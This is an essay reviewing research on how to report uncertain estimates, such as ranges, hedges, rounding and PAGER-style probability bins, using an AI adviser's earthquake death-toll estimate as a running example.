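Numbers can mislead as well, because readers draw conclusions from how exact they look. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people expected an estimate to be more accurate when it was given in finer units, even for the same length of time. The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the norms of cooperative conversation. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a precise figure as a sign of the speaker's confidence. Neither study involved an AI adviser. A language model can produce four digits as easily as one, so the exactness of its figures may not indicate how much information supports them.

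Rounding uncertain numbers can make them less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues studied nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events. When they rounded the forecasters' probabilities into a few broad categories, like those that intelligence agencies use, the forecasts became less accurate.

Gregory Lewis summarises this research in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. Sorting probabilities into seven categories made everyone's Brier scores worse, though only by about 1% for typical forecasters. Rounding to the nearest 10% detectably worsened only superforecasters' scores, and rounding to the nearest 5% didn't detectably worsen even theirs. Lewis thinks rounding still did harm in the other cases, but too little for the tests to detect, because if forecasts contain any information, discarding some of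 it shouldn't improve them.

He also points out that rounding is a poor way to signal doubt. A reader who sees "10%" can't tell whether it means exactly 10% or anywhere from 5% to 15%, and "roughly 1,000" leaves open which digits are in doubt. He suggests keeping the exact estimate and stating its *resilience*, meaning how much it is likely to change with more evidence or thought. In one of his examples, he puts the chance of famine in South Sudan at 12% and expects that estimate to change by 6 percentage points if he spends another five hours on the question.

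The earthquake example shows where each side is right. Suppose the adviser calculates a median of 2,870 deaths, with a 90% range from a tenth of that to ten times that. The table shows three ways of reporting this estimate, the range a literal-minded reader might infer from each, and the probability, given the adviser's beliefs, that the true toll falls within that range.

| Wording | A literal reading | Chance that it contains the toll |
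|---|---|---|
| "2,870 deaths" | 2,865 to 2,875 | 0.1% |
| "3,000 deaths" | 2,500 to 3,500 | 10% |
| "Thousands of deaths" | 1,000 to 10,000 | 59% |

The exact figure looks like a count of actual deaths. The round figure is better, but a reader could still think it accurate to within a few hundred. "Thousands of deaths" is the safest of the three if the reader takes away nothing else, but it gives no best guess and leaves out the 20% chance that the toll is above 10,000.

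Rounding the estimate from 2,870 to 3,000 adds only 0.1% to the average squared error on the logarithmic scale. That error is the variance of the adviser's belief plus the square of any shift in the estimate. Here the variance is 1.40², or 1.96, and the shift is 0.044. Rounding to the nearest power of ten, 1,000, would add 57%. One significant figure is therefore usually enough for a final estimate this uncertain, although a number such as 1,490 needs two, because rounding it to 1,000 would add 8%.

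Lewis's warning applies more strongly to the steps before the final answer. If an adviser multiplies three factors of 1.4 and rounds each down to 1, the result is too low by a factor of 2.7. The adviser should keep the exact values during the calculation and round once at the end. Probabilities also need more care than death tolls, since rounding 12% to 10% in an estimate of the value of famine prevention changes the answer by a sixth.

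### Saying how far the estimate could move

Lewis uses "resilience" for two different things. In one example he guesses that the Mediterranean covers 300,000 square kilometres and says he expects to be off by an order of magnitude. (The true area is about 2.5 million, so his warning was accurate.) The warning describes how far the estimate may be from the truth, as a 90% range does. In the famine example, he is describing how far today's estimate may be from a later, better-informed one.

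An official needs to know both how wide an estimate's range is and how soon the estimate could change. A forecast of next year's earthquake deaths and an estimate of the death toll from an earthquake this morning might have equally wide ranges, but only the second could change completely by evening.

The two statements have to agree with each other. Suppose the adviser expects tonight's field reports to narrow its range from a factor of ten either way to a factor of four. If its beliefs stay roughly lognormal, today's variance equals the variance that will remain tonight plus the variance of the move in the estimate. On the logarithmic scale, the likely move is therefore

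√((ln 10)² − (ln 4)²) = √(5.30 − 1.92) = 1.84

which is a factor of about 6.3. The adviser should give a 90% chance that tonight's median will lie between roughly 480 and 19,000. If it promised a much narrower range by tonight and also called its current estimate stable, it would be contradicting itself.

A good answer might read: "About 3,000 deaths, with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000. There is an even chance that tonight's reports will at least double or halve this estimate." The number is round, as Lewis's opponents would like, but the words around it express the doubt. Lewis offers no experiment on whether readers understand such statements. He accepts that they are a waste of effort for small matters, such as telling a friend when you'll be back from town.

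### "I'm not sure, but"

AI systems often express doubt in words without giving a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

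| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't establish that first-person wording works better. Within each group, impersonal hedges had a larger effect on the answers they were attached to, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, which suggests that the phrase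 made them warier of the whole system. They were also less willing to use the system again.

The hedges carried no information, because the researchers attached them at random to right and wrong answers. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to distrust it was useful. An impersonal hedge raised readers' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If readers reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random impersonal hedges would lower their accuracy by about 9 points, and first-person hedges would lower it by about 2.

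Hedges are more useful when they match the model's actual confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

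Both studies used questions with a right answer, so neither shows how people respond to a hedged estimate of a quantity. "I'm not sure, but about 3,000 people have died" might make an official more cautious, but the official can't tell from it whether the estimate could be wrong by 10% or by a factor of ten, which matters when deciding how many field hospitals to send.

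## Whether giving a range costs the adviser trust or influence

A range gives an official more information than "I'm not sure", but many human advisers hesitate to give one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes a US National Academies report warning that people generally dislike uncertainty and may blame it on poor science. If so, an official who reads "3,000 deaths, with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000" will think less of the adviser than one who reads only "3,000 deaths". But the official may instead trust the adviser more for admitting that nobody can count the dead within hours of an earthquake.

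Trust does not guarantee influence, because an official can think an adviser is honest and competent and still ignore its estimate. In some experiments, researchers ask people how much they trust a number and its source, while in others they measure whether people replace their own estimates with the adviser's.

### Trust in the number and in its source

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a figure about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read, for example, that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

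| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but its effects on trust could have been due to chance. The verbal warning clearly lowered trust in both the number and the writers. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal warning. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

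In a test on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 people read an article about unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version thought the figure was less certain but no less trustworthy. However, the range was very narrow, and these readers already thought highly of the statisticians.

The third online experiment used a much wider range, 17,000 to 215,000, around a best guess that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Trust in the number hardly changed when people saw both the best guess and the range. It fell by about half a point when they saw the range without a best guess, or saw "116,000 (±99,000)". Only about 150 people read each version, so chance may explain part of this difference, and the ± format did not significantly reduce trust in the next experiment. Still, the result is a reason to give a best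 guess alongside a wide range.

The next experiment used a more divisive figure, net migration from the EU to Britain in 2017, which was estimated at 101,000 with a range of 68,000 to 132,000. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figure less than others did, but adding the range affected both groups in much the same way.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People read that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly lowered trust in the source.

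People in China, Mexico, Sweden and Australia trusted the number more to begin with than people in France, Japan, Germany and Britain. But adding a range reduced trust by a similar amount almost everywhere. The drop was larger in South Korea, which ranks high on an index of national discomfort with uncertainty. Japan and France also rank high, but the range had no unusual effect there.

A second study by Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in Britain figures for daily COVID-19 deaths. The current figure was 555, with a range of 439 to 698, and the forecast for the following week was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Neither range significantly changed trust in the number or its source. But an earlier study that Kerr and colleagues cite found that people trusted scientists less when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths came as a range.

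Some of these reassuring results may mean only that people paid little attention to the range. In the British study, people who saw a range did not think the death figures were any less certain than people who saw the number alone did. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. A range that readers barely notice can't reduce their trust much, but it also tells them little. These results may not apply to a range as wide as 300 to 30,000, which an official is unlikely to overlook.

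### Whether people follow the advice

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on influence, with 12 studies and 17,615 people in the United States. Participants made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range. In most studies, they then chose which of the two predictions to submit and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The advice came from a statistical model in ten studies and from a human adviser in two.

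In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The table shows four of the studies, including the exception.

| What people predicted | Range around the best guess | Chose the advice without a range | Chose the advice with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team's points in a basketball game | ±17 points (90%) | 18.7% | 25.0% |
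| Hits in a baseball game | ±9 hits (90%) | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Total points in an American football game | ±15 points (75%) | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| How many of 100 people gave a certain answer | ±7 to 10 people (95%) | 34.8% | 40.8% |

The one-point drop in the baseball study could easily be due to chance. Across the sports studies, giving a range typically produced a small gain of about 3 percentage points. Most people still preferred their own predictions, even when the model's were better on average.

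In July 2020, a study asked 3,622 people to predict the total number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States by 1 August. They then saw a forecast from one of 16 real models, such as 146,000 deaths with a 95% range of 140,000 to 158,000, and could revise their prediction. People who saw only the best guess moved 48% of the way towards it on average, and those who also saw the range moved 52%.

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. One is that people know the future is uncertain, so they find an adviser who allows for this more credible. In the study about other people's answers, participants rated the same best guesses as more accurate when they came with a range. Whether the range was 75% or 95% made no significant difference, so people may have valued the sign of careful thinking more than the width. An experiment on sea-level forecasts fits this explanation. Lauren Howe and colleagues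 gave 1,174 American adults either a best guess alone or a best guess with worst and best cases (Stanford News, 2019). Gaertig and Simmons cite it among the studies in which admitting uncertainty did not reduce trust and sometimes increased it.

Another proposed explanation is that a range shows people when their own guess is implausible. In the COVID-19 study, 76% of first guesses fell outside the model's range. When these people saw the range, they moved 56% of the way towards the advice, compared with 49% without it. People whose guesses were already inside the range moved less when they saw it (37% rather than 43%), perhaps because they took it as confirmation.

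This matters for very uncertain quantities, because a wider range contains more people's first guesses. If both effects in the COVID-19 study had stayed the same size, the range would have reduced the model's average influence once more than about 54% of guesses fell inside it. But in the sports studies, between 70% and 95% of guesses fell inside the range, and it didn't significantly reduce the advice's influence on the people who made those guesses in any of the studies. In the largest study, the range increased that influence. The analysis was also exploratory, so the fall in influence in the COVID-19 study is a warning rather than a settled finding.

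A range can give bad advice more influence. In one baseball study, the human adviser's best guesses were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were better. Adding a range still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. An AI model can put a plausible range around a bad estimate as easily as around a good one.

### Why a wide range can look like ignorance

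A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, but it can also make the forecaster look ignorant. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C, which is almost certainly right but doesn't help a visitor to pack.

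Researchers showed people forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so it can't be more likely to contain the truth. When asked which forecast conveyed more uncertainty, most people chose the wide one. But only about 40% chose it when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, although it was logically the right answer. The five experiments that compared these questions had 923 participants in total.

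The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described this conflict in 1995 as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Løhre and colleagues recount that Yaniv and Foster found people sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. If 3,100 people died in the earthquake, for example, an official might later judge "2,500 to 3,000" a better answer than "300 to 30,000". That preference can be reasonable if the narrow answer was only slightly wrong and much more useful. But it rewards advisers for narrowing their ranges, particularly when nobody checks how often those ranges miss.

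Rude, Fox and Hershfield propose in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (2023) that whether people prefer a range or a single number depends on why they think the answer is uncertain. They asked 299 people to compare two financial advisers. One predicted that a $2,500 investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other $5,000 to $7,000. People who thought the result depended mostly on chance tended to prefer the range, while people who thought an expert could know it tended to prefer the single number. The correlation was 0.43 for investments, 0.36 for builders' bids and 0.35 for climate projections. These are only correlations, so people who like ranges may just be more inclined to attribute results to chance.

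If the theory is right, an adviser who gives a range for the death toll of this morning's earthquake risks losing trust. The toll is mostly settled, so an official may feel that a competent adviser ought to know it, while a range for next year's toll might seem more reasonable. However, van der Bles and colleagues also used figures about the past and present, and ranges reduced trust in those figures only slightly. Kerr and colleagues found that a range's effect on trust did not differ significantly between current and future deaths.

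Different methods may explain some of this disagreement. Van der Bles, Kerr, Gaertig and their colleagues showed each person one version of the advice. Løhre, Rude and their colleagues asked people to compare two advisers side by side, which makes it easy to notice that one range is wider. An official who asks two AI systems the same question makes a similar comparison, and may see the one with the narrower range as more expert. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. If those people favour narrow ranges, the training will encourage overconfidence, even though most users later see only one answer.

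Experienced readers may trust a range more than a single number. In a survey reported in *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023), sophisticated investors saw both for a company's future earnings and overwhelmingly found the range more informative and more credible. The paper also found that companies often gave single numbers when analysts disagreed most about their earnings, so investors had good reason not to treat a single number as a sign of confidence.

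Trust also depends on how a range changes over time. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015), in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, found that people trusted a climate expert more when a revised range was narrower than the original than when it was wider. An adviser that first reports 1,500 to 6,000 deaths and later has to widen the range to 300 to 30,000 may therefore lose trust twice, once for the error and again for the correction. It is safer to start with an honest wide range and narrow it as reports arrive.

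### What happens as an AI adviser's range grows

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested a much greater variety of widths and presented the advice as coming from an AI system. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 American houses, saw the AI's range, and could then revise their estimates. The ranges extended from 3% to 90% either side of the centre, so for a centre of $100,000, the narrowest would be $97,000 to $103,000 and the widest $10,000 to $190,000.

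The next table shows how far people moved towards the centre of the range when the AI said its uncertainty came from natural variation in house prices. The figures are calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Person's first estimate | Range of ±3% | Range of ±90% |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | 87% of the way | 57% of the way |
| Inside the range | 30% of the way | 33% of the way |

When people's first estimates lay outside the AI's range, a wider range influenced them less. People whose first estimates lay inside the range changed their estimates much less than those outside it, and the width made almost no difference to them. The widest ranges also contained far more of the first estimates, which further reduced the AI's influence as its uncertainty grew.

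Attributing the uncertainty to the AI's own lack of knowledge seemed to make the loss steeper. The table's 57% would become 42%, but the difference between the two explanations could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). A second experiment, also with 80 people, found no significant difference between the two sources of uncertainty. Some people saw a separate rating for each source, from "very low" to "very high". On average, they moved 88% of the way to the centre when both ratings were very low, but only 18% when both were very high. In at least half of the cases where both were very high, they ignored the advice completely.

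People were right to rely less on the wide ranges. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, and in the first experiment they placed the centre of each range further from the true price as the range grew. At ±90%, the centre was wrong by about two thirds of the price. The experiments had no group that saw a single number, so they don't show whether the AI would have kept more influence by hiding its uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues also gave no best guess, so people had to find the centre of the range themselves or treat every price within it as equally likely.

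A trial now under way will compare a single number with a range for an AI system's reliability, not for the quantity it helps estimate. In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, Nguyen (2026) plans to have 300 people estimate the calories in photographed meals with the system's help. One group will read that the system was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, and another that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100. Nguyen predicts that the range will lower reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and raise it among people who like them. The trial runs until 31 December 2026, and no results are public yet. A null result won't settle the question, because by Nguyen's account the trial is too small to rule the effect out.

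### How far the findings reach

The table compares ranges from these experiments with the one for the earthquake.

| Source | Range shown | Upper bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaertig and Simmons | 140,000 to 158,000 deaths | 1.1 |
| Gaertig and Simmons | 30 to 60 points | 2 |
| Rude and colleagues | $5,000 to $7,000 | 1.4 |
| Kerr and colleagues | 371 to 1,081 deaths a day | 2.9 |
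| Kerr and colleagues | 10% to 34% of patients | 3.4 |
| Løhre and colleagues | 1.1 to 6.4°C | 5.8 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues | 17,000 to 215,000 people | 12.6 |
| Holstein and colleagues | $10,000 to $190,000 | 19 |
| Earthquake example | 300 to 30,000 deaths | 100 |

None of these experiments used a range spanning close to a factor of 100. The best evidence that a range increases influence comes from ranges spanning a factor of about two or less, and Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to ranges of reasonable size. Of the experiments that compared a range with a number alone, only the one on falling unemployment used a range spanning more than a factor of ten, and it measured trust, not influence.

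Giving a range probably reduces trust in the adviser very little, but it may well reduce the adviser's influence. Van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues found that adding a range to a best guess hardly changed trust in the source at any width they tested, and that saying the number "could be higher or lower" was usually worse for trust. To see how influence could fall, suppose an official's first guess is 12,000 deaths and the adviser's median is 3,000. A range of 1,500 to 6,000 would show that the official's guess is implausible, while a range of 300 to 30,000 includes it and gives the official little reason to reconsider. A best guess is especially important with the wide range, because an official who sees only the range may take its midpoint of 15,150 as support for 12,000.

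An honest adviser should expect to lose some influence. If the official's guess of 12,000 and the adviser's estimate of 3,000 are each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and their errors are independent, the official should give them equal weight and settle on 6,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the adviser instead claims to be accurate within a factor of two, the official would give its estimate 92% of the weight by the same method and settle on about 3,400. An adviser that narrowed its range to seem more useful would therefore get nearly twice the weight its evidence justifies.

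## Showing a quantity that spans powers of ten: casualty estimates

An adviser that keeps its honest range of 300 to 30,000 deaths still has to present it in a form people can use. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has dealt with this problem publicly since 2010. Its automatic system, PAGER, estimates how many people an earthquake has killed, generally within 30 minutes, and alerts governments, aid agencies and the press. PAGER gives the probability that the death toll lies in each of several bins, most of which span a factor of ten.

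### From shaking to deaths

USGS's *PAGER* (2010) describes how the system estimates deaths from an earthquake. Once seismologists have the earthquake's location and magnitude, a program called ShakeMap estimates how strongly the ground shook in each place, allowing for depth, distance and soft soil. PAGER combines these estimates with a population database to count the people exposed to each level of shaking. It then multiplies each count by a death rate for the affected country and adds up the results.

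Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne (2009), in *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach*, worked out these death rates from past earthquakes. The share of people killed at shaking intensity S is

Φ(ln(S/θ)/β)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value, and θ and β are numbers fitted to each country's history. For Turkey they were 10.97 and 0.10. Shaking of intensity 9 would therefore kill about 2,400 people in a Turkish town of 100,000, but intensity 8 would kill only about 80. If ShakeMap is wrong by a single step on the intensity scale, the estimate for that town changes 30-fold. Buildings matter even more. With California's numbers, intensity 9 would kill about three people out of the same 100,000.

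To measure the model's error, the researchers compared its estimates for past earthquakes with the recorded deaths. The errors roughly followed a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale of 1.52 for Turkey, 1.89 for Venezuela and 2.38 for Myanmar. The adviser in our earthquake example has a standard deviation of 1.40, which gives a 90% range of a factor of ten either way. PAGER's figures imply factors of 12 for Turkey, 22 for Venezuela and 50 for Myanmar. These ranges may be too narrow, because the researchers measured the errors on the same earthquakes they used to fit the death rates. Venezuela's figure was based on only eight earthquakes.

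### The earthquake example in PAGER's format

Each bin's probability is the chance of exceeding its lower limit minus the chance of exceeding its upper limit. The table shows the example beside two real forecasts, as news outlets reported them.

| Deaths | Earthquake example | Venezuela, June 2026 | Myanmar, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 59% | 33% | 22% |
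| 10,000 to 100,000 | 19% | 42% | 35% |
| Over 100,000 | under 1% | 17% | 36% |

PAGER draws these percentages as a bar chart and adds a colour. Green means no expected deaths, yellow 1 to 99, orange 100 to 999, and red 1,000 or more. Each colour has a suggested level of response, from none for green to international help for red. The colour depends on the median, so the official's earthquake would get a red alert for deaths, with a 22% chance that the true toll falls in a lower band. PAGER makes a similar estimate of economic losses, and the overall alert is the higher of the two.

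*Impact-Based Earthquake Alerts with the U.S. Geological Survey's PAGER System* (Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2012) reports that USGS chose ranges because people could easily misunderstand and misuse a median on its own. The alert colour is a much cruder summary than the bars. Death tolls of 1,200 and 120,000 are both red, although the larger disaster would need far more help.

USGS warns in its guide to the one-page display that the calculation behind the bars leaves out some sources of uncertainty, as well as deaths from landslides and tsunamis. An AI adviser that repeats PAGER's probabilities as its own would need to allow for both omissions.

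### Forecasts and later counts

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. PAGER's four probabilities in the table fit a lognormal distribution almost exactly, with a median of about 15,600 deaths and a 90% range of roughly 630 to 390,000. The first official count, two days later, was 920. By 17 August the toll had reached 6,438 (Xinhua, *Venezuela reports 6,438 deaths from June twin earthquakes*, 2026), and a week later it was 6,509 (Smith, *Death Toll from Venezuelan Earthquakes Reaches 6,509*, 2026). PAGER's median was about 2.4 times that last figure, while the first official count was about one-seventh of it.

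Early counts were also far too low after the Turkish earthquake of February 2023. The authorities had counted 1,651 deaths within about a day, but the final toll in Turkey was more than 50,000. *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates* (2021) proposes revising PAGER's forecast using the growth of such counts over the first day, which gives information that a single early count doesn't. An AI adviser that searches the news on the first evening will find low counts and shouldn't treat them as estimates of the final toll.

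PAGER's estimates for Myanmar changed as USGS revised its information, and news outlets carried different versions. TASS reported a 34% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and a 22% chance of more, which implies a median of about 15,000. The version in the table, from Asia Business Daily, implies a median of about 40,000. ReliefWeb's *Myanmar* (2025) reported 3,603 deaths in the country two weeks after the earthquake, with 141 people still missing. The two medians were about four and eleven times the reported death toll.

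Even the second forecast's 90% range would have contained the count, but only because it ran from about 650 to 2.5 million. The display never shows a number as high as 2.5 million, because its top bin is "over 100,000". This spares readers an implausible upper bound, but it also hides how much of the forecast depends on the extreme tail.

In 2011, PAGER's first alert for an earthquake near Van, Turkey, was red for deaths. Wald and colleagues report that USGS lowered it to orange a day later, which matched the final toll of about 600. Rapid estimates made inside Turkey were more accurate from the start, probably because they used better local data on shaking and buildings.

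Three earthquakes are too few to show whether PAGER is calibrated. Wald and colleagues also checked 16 alerts of yellow or above from PAGER's first months. The first overall alert level was right six times, too high five times and too low five times. The final level was right nine times and off by one level the other seven. Corrette, Marano and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts*, found that estimates for earthquakes with many deaths were within an order of magnitude.

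*PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more impressive 95% accuracy, mainly for separating harmless earthquakes from serious ones. But 10,063 of the 10,513 alerts PAGER had produced by the end of 2025 were green, so a system that always issued "green" would probably have scored about as well. Neither this figure nor the check of alert levels tests whether the probabilities in the bins are well calibrated.

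Wald and colleagues also wrote that USGS preferred its first estimates to err low, because a false high alert can set off a large response, while a low one can be raised minutes later. They were considering more conservative first alerts, though without systematically underestimating losses. Delaying the alert is a safer way to act on that preference because it doesn't bias the estimate. At USGS, an expert can already hold back an orange or red alert for up to about 20 minutes while the earthquake's details become clearer, and important users learn in the meantime that a review is under way.

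### The Iraq survey and the dartboard

A very wide range met a much more hostile audience in October 2004. Les Roberts and colleagues, in *Mortality Before and After the 2003 Invasion of Iraq*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, estimated that 98,000 more Iraqis had died since the invasion than would otherwise have done so. The 95% range was 8,000 to 194,000. (This was an earlier survey than the two estimates of violent deaths that van der Bles and colleagues compared.)

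Interviewers visited 988 households in 33 randomly chosen clusters and asked who had died before and after the invasion. Outside the city of Falluja, the death rate rose from 5.0 to 7.9 per 1,000 people a year. Multiplying the increase of 2.9 per 1,000 by about 24 million people and a year and a half gives roughly 100,000 extra deaths. The researchers left out the Falluja cluster because it was so extreme, accounting for about two thirds of all the violent deaths in the survey.

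Fred Kaplan, a columnist at the magazine *Slate*, responded with an article headed "100,000 Dead—or 8,000". He said the range meant the true number could be anywhere within it, and concluded, "This isn't an estimate. It's a dart board." Kaplan was right that the range was enormous, but wrong to treat 8,000 as just as good an answer as 98,000.

Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve, as the almost symmetrical range suggests. The standard deviation is then about 47,000. A toll within 5,000 of the best guess is about five times as probable as one between 8,000 and 18,000, although both bands are 10,000 wide. (Strictly, a survey's confidence interval describes how often the method would capture the truth over many surveys. Reading it as a probability for this survey assumes that nobody knew anything about the toll beforehand.)

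Defenders of the survey made this point at the time. Daniel Davies, a financial analyst writing on the blog Crooked Timber, added that anyone who took 8,000 seriously had to take 194,000 seriously too. The whole range was also above zero, which was evidence that the death rate had risen. Lila Guterman, a journalist, wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2005 that she had called about ten biostatisticians and mortality experts, and none of them disputed the study's methods or conclusions. The figure was still imprecise. The wide range was an honest result of a small survey in a war, and other errors, such as families misremembering dates, could have made the true uncertainty wider.

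PAGER's bins would have made it much harder to read the survey as Kaplan did. Assuming the same bell curve, the survey implies a 3% chance of fewer than 10,000 deaths, a 49% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 and a 48% chance of more than 100,000. But the best guess is almost exactly at the 100,000 boundary, so a reader might mistake one forecast for two competing ones.

Kaplan's misreading is common. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues tested how people picture the probabilities inside a numerical range. People varied widely, and those who were better with numbers were more likely to picture a bell curve. Adding a best guess made people more likely to picture one, and simple graphics made their interpretations more alike. Kaplan misread the range even though the Lancet paper included a best guess, so a best guess helps only if readers notice it and understand what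 it is for.

Others left out the range. The paper's summary gave it beside 98,000 in the findings, but the closing interpretation gave only "about 100 000 excess deaths, or more". *The Guardian*'s headline was "100,000 Iraqi civilians dead, says study". This made the number look more certain and also changed what it measured, because the survey had counted deaths of every kind and had not separated civilians from fighters.

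### Dots, error bars and logarithmic axes

Researchers have found that a picture can help if it lets people count outcomes. Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot in *When (ish) Is My Bus?* (2016). It replaces a smooth probability curve with a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so a reader can find the chance of missing a bus by counting the dots before a certain time. The variance of people's probability estimates was modestly lower with dots than with a smooth curve, by a factor of about 1.15.

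Michael Fernandes and colleagues then tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants chose when to leave for a bus and earned money according to the result. Those who saw a 50-dot plot earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted time. Curves showing the chance that the bus would have arrived by each minute did nearly as well. Both displays beat text that gave a single probability. How well the text worked depended on which probability the researchers chose, a choice that an adviser writing in words also has to make.

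For the official's earthquake, a plot with 20 dots would put 4 between 100 and 1,000 deaths, 12 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 4 above 10,000. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 30,000, about half the dots would crowd into the first tenth of the line. This problem didn't arise in the bus experiments, because bus delays vary by minutes rather than by factors of ten.

A logarithmic axis spreads the dots out by giving each factor of ten the same length, but many readers misread such axes. Alessandro Romano and colleagues, in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), showed Americans a graph of deaths and asked which of two weeks had more. About 84% answered correctly with an ordinary axis and 41% with a logarithmic one. Scientists misread them too. When Duncan Menge and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America for *Logarithmic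 Scales in Ecological Data Presentation May Cause Misinterpretation* (2018), 93% interpreted graphs correctly with ordinary axes, compared with 56% when both axes were logarithmic.

Wald and colleagues write that PAGER's users tend to understand the uncertainty in its logarithmic scale, but they report no test of this. PAGER has one advantage over an ordinary logarithmic graph. It prints the limits of every bin, so a reader can use "1,000 to 10,000: 59%" without judging any distance along an axis.

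Error bars, the thin lines that show a range on a chart, can also mislead readers. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (2014), Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher found that when an error bar crosses the top of a solid bar, people judge values inside the solid bar to be likelier than values equally far above its top. On a chart of the earthquake estimate, this would encourage an official to discount tolls above 3,000, even though they have a 50% probability. Using shapes that faded out towards the extremes, or were wider where the probability was higher, reduced this bias.

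An easy-to-read picture can leave out information someone needs. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2026), Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt of RWTH Aachen University had 104 people answer ten customer emails with help from a simulated AI. The AI ranked eight possible replies for each email. One group saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal, and the other saw it as a green, yellow or red traffic light.

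The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task, or in their accuracy on seven of the ten emails. The group with decimals was more accurate on two of the others. The traffic-light group was more accurate on the third, where 88% chose correctly, compared with 66% of the group with decimals.

The researchers explain two of these results by where the colours changed. In one case, the first two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24 and appeared in yellow and red, which may have made the second reply, which was correct, look worse than it was. In the other, scores of 0.57 and 0.43 both appeared in yellow, so people could see that the choice was open. PAGER's alert colours have the same weakness, because an estimate of 990 deaths gets an orange alert and an estimate of 1,010 gets a red one.

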